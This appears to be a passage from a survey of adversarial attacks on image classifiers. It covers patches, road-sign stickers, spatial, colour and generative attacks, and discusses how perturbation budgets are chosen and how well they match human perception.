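An attacker can also cover part of an image, rotate, bend or recolour the whole image, or generate a new one. These changes are often very large in Lp norms. A patch on a tenth of a 224 by 224 image covers about 71 by 71 pixels and can turn any of them from black to white. If its values change by 0.5 on average, its L2 size is about 61, ten times the largest L2 size possible under an L∞ limit of 4/255. Each of these attacks therefore needs its own limit in place of ε.

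### Patches

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, let the attacker replace one region of the image completely and leave the rest alone. They measured the patch by its share of the image area. Like a universal perturbation, a single patch has to work on most images, and it also has to work wherever it lands. For a patch q and a target label t, they solved

maximise E[ log pₜ(A(q, x, T)) ]

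where E is an average over random images x and random placements T, and A pastes the patch into the image after shifting, rotating and scaling it. At each step the attack draws new images and placements, and follows the gradient with respect to the patch's pixels.

Brown and colleagues trained one patch on five ImageNet networks together and tested it at each size on 400 random images. In a black-box version, they trained on four of the networks and tested on the fifth. A picture of a real toaster, pasted in at the same sizes, worked far less well than a patch designed to produce the label "toaster". They think the patch works because each training image has one label, so the network learns to pick out the most prominent object, and the patch is more prominent to the network than any real object.

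The patch also worked when printed. VGG-16 labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, but "toaster" with 99% confidence once the printed patch lay beside the banana. The patch also worked on a phone app whose model the researchers did not know, but only when it filled much of the picture.

Later patch attacks differ in how they search for an effective patch. *ImageNet-Patch* (2022), a set of ready-made patches for testing models, lists a black-box method that chooses the patch's position and texture by reinforcement learning. A patch designed for one image can be placed more effectively than a universal one. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* (2024) describes an attack by Wu and others that puts a square of adversarial noise where it is most likely to cause an error.

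### Averaging over viewpoints and lighting

Ordinary adversarial examples often stop working when the camera moves or the light changes. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, included such changes in the optimisation. Their method, Expectation over Transformation (EOT), is the one that Brown and colleagues adapted for the patch. It solves

maximise E[ log pₜ(T(x′)) ] subject to E[ d(T(x′), T(x)) ] < ε and 0 ≤ x′ ≤ 1

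where x′ is the altered image and T is a random transformation, such as a rotation, a change of brightness or added noise. The limit ε applies to the average distance after the transformation, which is the difference that reaches the classifier. For d, they used the L2 distance in LAB, a colour scale on which equal distances look roughly equally different to people. In practice they replaced the limit with a penalty, as Carlini and Wagner had done.

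For a solid object, x is the surface colouring and T renders the object with a random viewpoint, lighting and background. Once the viewpoint and lighting are fixed, each pixel of the rendering is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. Athalye and colleagues averaged over 40 renderings per step. For objects they meant to print, they also included camera noise and the 3D printer's colour errors in the random transformations.

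The table shows results on Inception v3 with randomly chosen target labels.

| Test | Originals labelled correctly | Altered versions labelled correctly | Altered versions given the target label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 70.0% | 0.9% | 96.4% |
| 200 solid objects, simulated | 68.8% | 1.1% | 83.4% |
| Printed turtle, target "rifle" | 100% | 2% | 82% |
| Printed baseball, target "espresso" | 100% | 10% | 59% |

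The figures for the altered printed objects come from 100 photographs of each, taken from many viewpoints. The remaining 16% of turtle photographs got some other wrong label. Tests of two objects on one classifier prove that such objects exist, but they are weak evidence of how often the method would succeed with other objects or classifiers. Perturbations had to be larger to work under more kinds of transformation.

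### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, attacked real stop signs. An attacker can't alter the background behind a sign, and a camera may not register faint changes, so they confined strong changes to the sign itself. They solved

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[ L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), t) ]

The mask M is 1 where the attacker may put a sticker and 0 elsewhere. The images xᵢ include real photographs of the sign from different distances and angles, and synthetic variations. Tᵢ lines the stickers up with the sign in each image. NPS, the non-printability score, comes from earlier work by Sharif and others on adversarial eyeglass frames. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies the distances to all the colours the printer can produce, so a printable colour adds nothing to the score.

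Eykholt and colleagues chose where to place the stickers by first running the attack over the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrated the changes in the most vulnerable regions. They then placed a mask over those regions, shaped it to resemble graffiti, and ran the attack again with an L2 penalty. The mask's area and shape replace ε, and the penalty, weighted by λ, discourages strong changes within the mask.

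They tested two classifiers they had trained themselves: LISA-CNN on American road signs and GTSRB-CNN on German ones. For the lab tests, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. For the field tests, they filmed from a car approaching from about 250 feet away at up to 20 miles per hour, and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images that the classifier labelled as the chosen speed limit, counting only those for which it classified the unaltered sign correctly.

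| Classifier | Alteration of the stop sign | Lab | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | Poster covering the whole sign | 100% | 100% |
| LISA-CNN | Stickers resembling graffiti text | 66.7% | not reported |
| LISA-CNN | Black and white abstract stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| GTSRB-CNN | Black and white abstract stickers | 80% | 87.5% |

Each lab test used only 15 photographs, so a single photograph changes the result by 6.7 percentage points, and the difference between 80% and 87.5% means little. The graffiti text failed five times, four of them at the shortest distance, 5 feet.

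The researchers also cropped every image by hand to match the pictures used in the attack. When they cropped the images semi-randomly instead, the abstract stickers produced the target label 70% of the time on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, though they still produced some wrong label 90% and 100% of the time. A car also has to find a sign before it can classify it, and Eykholt and colleagues cite experiments by Lu and others in which adversarial road signs failed against the object detectors of the time. They report that they later extended their own attack to one detector. The road-sign results are therefore strong evidence about classifiers but much weaker evidence about how a car would respond.

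Many later studies only simulate the stickers. *Redesigning Traffic Signs to Mitigate Machine-Learning Patch Attacks* simulates a multi-sticker variant of this attack, the strongest it tested, and argues that printing errors and camera noise would make a real attack less effective.

### Rotations, shifts and bending

Suppose an MNIST-sized image shows a "1" as a white bar, 3 pixels wide and 20 tall, on a black background. Moving the bar one pixel to the right turns the 20 pixels on its left edge black and 20 pixels beyond its right edge white. A person would hardly notice, but the change has an L∞ size of 1, the largest possible, and an L2 size of √40 ≈ 6.3. Changing every pixel by 0.23 would give about the same L2 size, which is more than three times the average of 1.76 that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on MNIST.

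*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) limits how far the attacker can rotate and shift an image instead of how much the pixel values can change. The rotation can be up to 30 degrees either way, and the horizontal and vertical shifts can each be up to about 10% of the image size, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 on ImageNet. Because the attacker chooses only these three numbers, it can try every combination on a grid of 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts, 775 in all. The table compares the accuracy of ordinary networks under this and other searches.

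| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Gradient steps, 200 | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Grid | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random guesses did better than 200 gradient steps because the loss, as a function of angle and shift, has many low maxima and flat regions where the gradient search gets stuck. Under an L∞ limit, by contrast, PGD reaches local maxima that are nearly equally high. The two stronger searches need only the model's outputs, so they also work as black-box attacks.

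Rotating a picture cuts off its corners, which might explain some of the errors, so Engstrom and colleagues repeated the test on images with a black border wide enough to keep everything in view. Accuracy under the grid search was still only 6.6% on CIFAR-10 and 15.4% on ImageNet. Adversarial training against L∞ attacks raised accuracy under the grid search only to 6.0% on CIFAR-10 and lowered it to 1.2% on MNIST.

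**Bending.** Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, gave every pixel its own displacement. In their attack, stAdv, the pixel at position (u, v) takes its value from position (u + Δu, v + Δv) in the original. If that position falls between pixels, the attack interpolates between the four nearest ones, which makes the result differentiable. It then minimises

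L_adv + τ Σ √( (Δu_p − Δu_q)² + (Δv_p − Δv_q)² )

where L_adv is Carlini and Wagner's loss, the sum runs over neighbouring pixels p and q, and τ is 0.05. The sum takes the place of the norm. It penalises uneven bending and not movement as such, so shifting the whole image would cost nothing.

stAdv reached its target labels on about 99% of CIFAR-10 images. In a test with people, 93 participants saw altered and original photographs side by side for two seconds and picked the altered one as more realistic 47% of the time, where 50% would mean that they could not tell them apart. On a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ PGD, stAdv succeeded on 49.2% of images and the Carlini-Wagner attack on 21.4%. These rates are not at equal strength, because the Carlini-Wagner examples had an L∞ limit of 8 levels and stAdv had no fixed limit. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against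 Unforeseen Adversaries*, made a fixed-budget version called Elastic, which caps the displacements and then smooths them.

### Colour

In *Functional Adversarial Attacks*, Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) applied a single function to the colour of every pixel. Their attack, ReColorAdv, can turn all the red in a picture light red, but pixels that start the same colour must end the same colour. This mostly preserves edges and shading, so the colours can change more before a person notices.

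The attack chooses a new colour for each point on a grid of colours and interpolates for the colours in between. It optimises these choices by projected gradient descent on a loss that combines the difference of logits with a penalty for moving similar colours in different directions. Instead of ε, the attack limits how far any colour may move along each of three axes. In red, green and blue the limit is 0.1, or about 25 levels out of 255, which is three times the usual L∞ budget.

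Laidlaw and Feizi mostly used CIELUV, a colour scale that separates lightness from hue and in which distances roughly match the differences people see. They rescaled each axis to run from 0 to 1 and limited changes to 0.06 on each. They describe this limit as 6 units of lightness and 3 on the two colour axes, but their rescaling formula gives 12 on the colour axes.

ReColorAdv reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.2% to 3.0% when it changed colours in the CIELUV colour space, and to 5.9% in RGB. Converting the images to greyscale did not prevent the attack, which could still change lightness and reduced accuracy to 4.1%. A network trained with TRADES to resist L∞ attacks kept 59.2% accuracy under ReColorAdv, 53.6% under an L∞ attack and 26.6% under stAdv. Combining the three attacks reduced its accuracy to 5.7%. Some of that drop was to be expected, because a combined attack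 allows larger total changes than any of its parts.

### Moving brightness between pixels

The Wasserstein distance treats an image as a quantity of brightness spread over the pixels, and measures the least work needed to rearrange one image into another. With the total brightness scaled to 1, it is

W(x, x′) = min Σᵢⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

where Πᵢⱼ is the amount moved from pixel i to pixel j and Cᵢⱼ is the distance between them in pixels. The amounts leaving each pixel must add up to its value in x, and the amounts arriving must add up to its value in x′.

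Shifting a white bar on a black background by one pixel has a Wasserstein distance of 1, because all of the brightness moves one pixel. Dimming the bar by 10% and spreading that light over background pixels an average of 10 pixels away has the same distance, if no shorter moves would produce the same image. The L∞ distance is 1 for the shift and 0.1 for the dimming. The attacker can only move brightness, so they can't make the whole picture lighter. *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reports that the Wasserstein distance grows roughly in proportion to the size of common image changes, while the L2 distance does not.

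Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations*, used the Wasserstein distance as the budget for PGD. Because exact projection takes too much computation to repeat at every step, they added a term that favours spread-out movements, which makes a fast approximate projection possible. They also let brightness move only within a 5 by 5 window. At a radius of 0.1, which is equivalent to moving 10% of the brightness by one pixel, the attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network from 94.7% to 3%. After adversarial training with the same attack, accuracy under attack was 76%.

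The approximation weakened the attack. *Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (2020) computed exact distances and found that the projected images were always much closer to the original than the budget allowed. This hardly matters for the 3% accuracy, but the 76% is probably too high.

### Images made from scratch

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, dropped the original image. They define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that looks realistic to people and that the classifier labels differently from them. Their generator g(z, y) is a network trained to turn random numbers z and a class y into a picture of that class. The attacker picks a random starting point z⁰ and searches for a nearby z that minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

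- the cross-entropy of the attacked classifier for the target label;
- a penalty on each number in z that moves more than ε from its starting value;
- the cross-entropy of a second classifier for the intended class y, to keep the picture in that class.

Here ε limits how far the search can move among the generator's inputs, but it does not limit any distance between images. It is meant to keep the results varied, since the search might otherwise keep returning the same image.

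This procedure does not guarantee that a picture of a "3" still looks like a "3". *AT-GAN* (2019) points out that the second classifier's agreement can't establish that an image looks realistic to a person, so people have to check. Song and colleagues showed each image to five paid workers and took the majority vote. The workers chose a label, or "N/A" if the picture was not legitimate or fitted no class. On real MNIST digits, 99.6% of these majority votes matched the correct labels. Song and colleagues chose digits and the gender of faces because the answers are less ambiguous than for CIFAR-10.

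The first attacks were on two MNIST classifiers with certified defences. These come with a proof that no L∞ perturbation of up to 0.1 can succeed on more than 35.0% of images for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. Every generated image in the test already fooled the classifier. The reported success rate is the share of these images that the workers assigned to the intended class, which differs from the usual attack success rate. It was 86.6% and 88.8% for the two classifiers, but only 48.3% and 57.3% for the digit "1". These results do not contradict the proofs, which cover only small changes to existing images.

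The workers also tried to pick out the adversarial image from a pair that included a real one. For attacks on the first classifier, they were right 76.8% of the time with generated digits and 92.9% with PGD examples. The PGD budget had been raised until those examples fooled the classifier about as often as the generated digits did. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the generated digits were more convincing than the PGD examples, but workers could still often identify them.

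From 2023, researchers also used diffusion models for such attacks. These models start from noise and remove it in many small steps. At each step, the attack can push the unfinished image towards the wrong label, and later steps tend to remove whatever looks unnatural. To alter an existing photograph, the attacker adds a limited amount of noise and then removes it in the same way. The amount of noise controls how far the result can drift from the original. It is the closest equivalent to ε, but it doesn't guarantee that the result stays within a particular distance. People still need to check even realistic pictures, because a diffusion model can also produce a convincing picture of the wrong class.

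### Matching the strength of unlike attacks

The limits in the table below have no common unit.

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | In place of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial patch | pixels in one region | share of the image area |
| EOT | image or surface colours | average LAB distance after transformation |
| Road-sign stickers | colours inside a mask | area and shape of the mask |
| Rotation and shift | three numbers | degrees and pixels |
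| stAdv | a displacement for each pixel | unevenness of the displacements |
| ReColorAdv | one function of colour | largest move along each colour axis |
| Wasserstein attack | where the brightness lies | brightness moved × distance |
| Generated images | inputs to a generator | distance from the starting inputs |

Kang and colleagues compared such attacks by how hard they are to defend against. Their test suite for ImageNet models, ImageNet-UA, contains L1, Elastic and four new attacks, which change an image's JPEG compression coefficients or add fog, snow or a striped texture known as Gabor noise. Each attack optimises its own settings, such as the intensity and direction of the snowflakes, within a distortion size ε. In one experiment, ε ranged from 2 for one attack to 612,000 for another.

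The calibration uses adversarial training accuracy (ATA), the best accuracy under attack A at size ε that a standard network reaches after adversarial training against A itself. It works as follows:

1. Find the smallest useful size, the largest ε at which the trained network is still about as accurate as an ordinary network on clean images (within 3 points of 87% on their 100-class version of ImageNet).
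2. Find the largest useful size, the smallest ε that pushes the trained network's accuracy below 25% or produces images that confuse people.
3. Compute the ATA at sizes between these two, doubling ε each time. For Gabor noise this gives ten sizes, from 6.25 to 3,200.
4. Keep the six sizes whose ATA values are closest to those of the L∞ attack at its own six sizes.

A model's score against the attack is then

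UAR = 100 × (sum of its accuracies at the six sizes) / (sum of the six ATA values)

If a model's six accuracies add up to 280 points and the ATA values to 370, its UAR is 76. The mUAR is the mean UAR over the six attacks.

An ordinary network had an mUAR of 14.0, and adversarial training against L∞ attacks with an ε of 8 levels raised it to 42.2. Doubling ε to 16 raised the score against L∞ attacks from 82.6 to 89.1 but lowered the mUAR to 37.5, so the extra robustness was specific to the attack used in training. The best model in the comparison of L∞ and L2 training was trained against L2 attacks and had an mUAR of 50.7.

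Using six sizes helps because results at a single size can mislead. A network trained against L2 attacks, for example, looked robust to Elastic at small sizes but failed at large ones. However, the calibration treats attacks as equal when training against them recovers the same accuracy, so two attacks with equal ATA values may differ greatly in how visible they are. If an attack's search finds poor solutions, the trained network also looks more accurate than it should, and the calibration then selects larger distortions.

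## How perturbation budgets are chosen

Most papers that limit an Lp norm take their budget from earlier papers. This makes results comparable, but it is no evidence that the budget is right. Papers that justify their budget usually give one of two reasons: people can't see a change of that size, or a change of that size doesn't alter the correct label. These reasons lead to different budgets, because a picture of a horse can look plainly different and still show a horse.

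The table gives the usual budgets on the 0-to-1 scale, with an early influential use of each. For 4/255 it gives only a forerunner, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which tested networks at 2, 4, 8 and 16 levels out of 255 without singling out 4.

| Images | Norm | Usual budget | Early influential use |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | L∞ | 0.3 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 |
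| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues, 2017 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | 0.5 | Maini and colleagues, 2019 |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | 12 | Maini and colleagues, 2019 |
| ImageNet | L∞ | 4/255 | *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, 2016 |
| ImageNet, transfer attacks | L∞ | 16/255 | *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, 2016 |

L0 has no comparable standard, and studies of sparse attacks tend to report results at several budgets.

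### Where the numbers came from

Goodfellow and colleagues justified their smallest budget by the precision of image files. An 8-bit file discards any difference smaller than one level, so a classifier shouldn't react to one. That gave the ε of 0.007 in their best-known picture, a panda that GoogLeNet labels "gibbon" after the attack. File precision can't justify a much larger budget. For MNIST, they used the content of the images instead. They argued that because the digits are almost purely black and white, a classifier should tolerate a range of values 0.5 wide, which is an ε of 0.25 in each direction.

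Mądry and colleagues set the perturbation budget ε at 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and gave no reason for either number. They wrote only that the permitted changes should capture perceptual similarity. They also pointed out that an earlier paper's claim of 70% accuracy at an ε of 0.7 must have come from a weak attack, since that budget is large enough to turn any image grey. By 2019, Jordan and colleagues described 0.3 and 8/255 as the typical budgets for the two datasets.

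The CIFAR-10 budgets for L2 and L1 also spread through reuse. Maini and colleagues trained one network against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, with budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12 respectively, and Croce and Hein kept the L2 and L1 budgets. Neither of those two was converted from the L∞ budget.

The 16/255 budget can be traced to *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, in which Kurakin and colleagues limited their later experiments to 16 levels. They chose this limit because people would see at most a "small noise" in the picture, and because the attacks already caused plenty of errors at that size. The second reason shows only that the experiment didn't need a larger budget, and has nothing to do with what a person sees.

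Google Brain then organised the 2017 NIPS competition that Dong and colleagues won with their momentum attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organisers gave each batch of 100 images a random budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 levels and projected every submitted image to fit within it. Its description of the rules doesn't explain why they chose those four values. *CAAD 2018* (2018), which describes a contest with a range of 4 to 16, says the limit was meant to keep distortions "visually imperceptible", a stronger claim than the "small noise" of 2016. A year later, *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019) adopted 16/255, explaining only that it was the competition's limit, and doubled it for targeted attacks.

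### Why Goodfellow wants large budgets

In his 2018 overview, Goodfellow explains the perturbation budget ε as a response to a labeling problem. Testing a classifier on arbitrary images requires the correct label for each one, and paying people to label every attack image is slow and expensive. Researchers can instead copy the label from a nearby image that already has one, which he calls propagating labels. The budget is the distance within which the copied label can be trusted, and it would be unnecessary if someone could label every possible image. Goodfellow therefore calls it a common misconception that perturbations should be too small to notice. He argues that ε should be as large as the labels allow, because a larger ε tests the classifier on more of the possible images.

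On this view, a good norm places images with harmless changes close to the original and images of a different class far from it. Goodfellow compared four norms on MNIST by finding the closest pair of different digits under each one. He left out the digit 1 because many 1s look like 7s. The last row of the table shows a 4 with uniform random noise added, which is still clearly a 4.

| Pair of images | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
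|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest in L0: a 3 and a 7 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| Closest in L1: a 7 and a 9 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| Closest in L2: a 4 and a 9 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| Closest in L∞: a 4 and a 9 | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| A 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

An L2 budget ε must be at least 4.8 to include the noisy "4", but a budget that large also lets the attacker replace a "4" with a real "9" only 2.83 away. In L∞ the noise has a size of 0.3 and the closest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart, so a budget between those values allows the noise without letting the attacker replace one real digit with a different one.

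Adding a stroke that closes the top of a "4" turns it into a "9" and drastically changes only a small share of the pixels. L2 adds up the squared changes to all pixels, so a short new stroke can have a smaller L2 size than faint noise over the whole image. An L∞ budget limits how much each pixel can change, which prevents the attacker from fully drawing or erasing a stroke. Mądry and colleagues found the same weakness of L2 when they tested their MNIST network at an L2 budget of 4.5, and remarked that the perturbations could confuse even a person.

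The comparison favours L∞ because it uses noise that changes every pixel by a limited amount, which is the best case for that norm. Shifting a digit by one pixel is just as harmless but can have an L∞ size of 1. L0 and L1 also fail on the noise, but Goodfellow says that they can do better on other examples and that he mainly wants to discourage the use of L2.

The safe limit for ε is at most half the distance between classes. The "4" and the "9" are 0.76 apart, so the image halfway between them is 0.38 from each. With a budget above 0.38, that image would get both labels, so an ε of 0.75 is too large even though it is smaller than the gap.

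### Measured distances between classes

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) took four datasets and measured the L∞ distance from each training image to the nearest one with a different label. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains a subset of ImageNet's classes.

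| Dataset | Budget they took as typical | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

All four budgets are below the halfway point. For MNIST, however, Yang and colleagues took 0.1 as the typical budget, so the distance between classes is about seven times the budget. The usual budget of 0.3 lowers that ratio to about 2.5, but is still below the halfway point of 0.369. The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a handful of training images that were very noisy or appeared twice under different labels.

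They then proved that enough distance between classes makes perfect robustness possible in principle. Suppose that any two images of different classes are at least 2r apart, and that a classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. A perturbation of size r changes each distance by at most r, so the altered image is at most r from its own class and at least r from the others. Except in an exact tie, the classifier still gives it the right label. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) cites this result against the view that robust classifiers must give up some accuracy.

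This proof needs the distance between classes across all their possible members, but the measurements cover only the images in the dataset. Adding images can shrink the measured distance but never increase it. An attacker can also draw a "9" that is not in the dataset.

### Changes within the budget that alter the label

In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) looked for perturbations inside the norm ball that change what an image shows without changing the classifier's answer. Unlike ordinary adversarial examples, which exploit a classifier's excessive sensitivity, these exploit its lack of sensitivity. Classifiers with Lp robustness were more vulnerable to them than undefended classifiers.

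In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) used human labellers to measure how often a perturbation within the budget changes an image's true label. For each MNIST digit, their program slightly rotated and shifted images of other classes, found the one closest to the original, and altered the original to look more like it without exceeding the budget. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

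| L∞ budget | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Changes within the usual budget of 0.3 could turn between a fifth and a quarter of the digits into different digits. A classifier that keeps the original label on those images is wrong, but the standard test counts its answer as correct. Under L0, changing about 26 pixels on average turned 55% of the digits into different ones.

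The consequences are clearest for a network by Zhang and others that provably keeps the original label on at least 87% of test digits under any L∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that budget, the network agreed with the original labels 96% of the time but with people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the label stays the same, and at 0.4 the label often should change. Networks that Tramèr and colleagues trained with a larger ε agreed with people less often on the altered digits, and all of the robust models they compared did worse than an undefended network.

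A better distance measure would help, but Tramèr and colleagues show that a perfect one would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. A perfect distance would always rank images of the same class as closer than images of other classes, so anyone who had it could label any image correctly by its nearest labelled neighbour.

For colour photographs, the perturbation size at which labels stop being correct seemed for a while to be well above the usual budget. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) sets two limits for CIFAR-10: 16 levels out of 255, above which people notice the perturbation, and 30, above which they no longer recognise the class. Half the distance that Yang and colleagues measured is 27 levels. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Sharif and others in which perturbations of 25 levels reliably misled people. They also cite an ImageNet example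 in which 16 levels were enough to make a cat look like the print on a shower curtain, which is itself an ImageNet class.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that attacks within the usual budget of 8 levels can change the correct label of a CIFAR-10 image. Their best network kept the correct label on 7,371 of the 10,000 test images under attack. Three members of the team and the AI model GPT-4 then labelled the other 2,629 attacked images, and the three people rated their confidence as low or high. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By that rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a clear picture of something else, and most of the people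 gave the same wrong label as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

Assuming people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy under this attack would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues had separately fitted curves to results from many training runs, and the curves predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much computing power was used. They take this agreement as evidence that the benchmark itself limits robust accuracy. They propose removing the invalid images, which would raise their network's score from 73.7% to 79.5%.

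The figure of 727 is a rough estimate because it relies on only three raters, all from one team, and the rule for validity does not account for whether they could label the original photograph, which is sometimes hard at 32 by 32 pixels. It also applies to only one network. Perturbations that fool a very robust network tend to look like real changes to the object, whereas those that fool an ordinary network at the same ε usually look like noise. A budget that preserves labels when models are weak can therefore stop doing so as models improve. The human study still shows that perturbations within 8/255 can change what people see in some images, so a network that scored 100% on this benchmark would be mislabeling those images.

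### Different budgets for different images

A single ε is bound to be too large for some images and too small for others. Tramèr and colleagues define a natural limit for each image x, the size of the smallest perturbation that gives it a different correct label:

ε*(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that people would assign x + δ to another class

If the budget is smaller than ε*(x), a classifier can pass the test and still react to harmless changes just outside the budget, while a larger budget rewards the classifier for ignoring changes that matter. This is an argument for proposals to set budgets separately for each image or class. For example, a "4" that almost closes at the top would get a smaller budget than a plain "0".

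Computing ε*(x), the limit for an image x, requires asking people, which the budget was meant to avoid. Half the distance to the nearest image of another class is easier to compute, but it overestimates the limit wherever the dataset has gaps. The budget is easier to vary in training than in testing. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues drew a random ε of up to 16 levels for each training image, without regard to its content. They did this because networks trained at one fixed ε became robust only at that value.

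### Whether real attackers face such limits

Under the objections so far, an attacker must still stay close to a given image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) dispute this requirement in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They found well over fifty papers on defences that use the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random image from the dataset and may add a perturbation with an Lp norm of up to ε. They then looked for real situations that impose such rules. The table lists their five kinds of attacker, from most to least limited, with one of their examples for each.

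| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given image with changes that nobody can detect | no convincing case found |
| A given image, altered in any way that keeps its content | a pirated broadcast of a boxing match |
| Any input that doesn't look suspicious | a disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Any input that carries certain content | an advertisement in a spam image |
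| Any input | a fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Viewers of the pirated match want the attack to succeed and will tolerate cropping or a thick border. The spammer has no original image to stay close to. In many of these cases a less noticeable attack would be better, but an attacker who can't manage that will use a more noticeable one or start with a different image. Road signs were a common motivation for work on small perturbations, but Gilmer and colleagues observe that anyone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can knock it over. Doing so requires no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. The phishing pages described at the start fit their account.

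Goodfellow, who co-wrote that critique, defends norm budgets as a tool for basic research. He calls the norm ball a "toy game" and compares it to the fruit fly in biology. Its rules are clear, a computer can score it without human labellers, and defenders have found it very hard to win. He doesn't claim that it models a real threat, and writes that real attacks will not stay inside the ball.

This justification no longer claims that the game measures security, so it depends on whether progress in the game carries over to anything else. Goodfellow had hoped that some simple, general method would win the game and also do well on images that nobody can score automatically. By 2018 he was disappointed, because the best defences were trained directly on the perturbations used in the game and were not robust to perturbations outside the ball. Later results mostly support his view. For example,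 Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 network trained against L∞ perturbations and found that it had little robustness to L1 perturbations.

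## Whether the distances match human perception

Choosing a budget to keep changes invisible assumes that some norm separates the changes people notice from those they miss. Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, stated this assumption precisely enough to test. It holds that one norm p works for all images, and that each image x has its own threshold r(x). A typical person would see no difference between x and x + δ if ‖δ‖ₚ is below r(x), and would notice the difference if it is r(x) or more. Psychologists call this threshold the just noticeable difference. It is usually well below the size of change that would alter the correct label.

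Few researchers had checked whether pixel norms match human perception. Sen and colleagues surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, each with over 100 citations, used pixel norms in attacks. Of these 27, 20% assumed without evidence that the norms match perception, 50% used norms because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification.

### Equal norms, different pictures

The rotations, shifts and colour changes described earlier can be large in every norm and still look harmless. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, looked for the opposite failure, a change with a small norm that makes the picture look like something else.

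The three studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞, had 399 participants in total, all recruited online. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw adversarial examples meant to fool only a network, and a third saw examples meant to fool people as well. The networks were the adversarially trained ones from Mądry and colleagues.

For L0, the JSMA attack produced the second group's digits, and a researcher made the third group's with an image editor. For L2 and L∞, the same gradient attack produced both groups' images, except that it steered one group's towards high structural similarity to the original (a measure defined later in this section) and the other's towards low similarity. The table gives the participants' average accuracy.

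| Images | Size of the change | Unaltered | Meant to fool the network | Meant to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 | 4.9% and 4.5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

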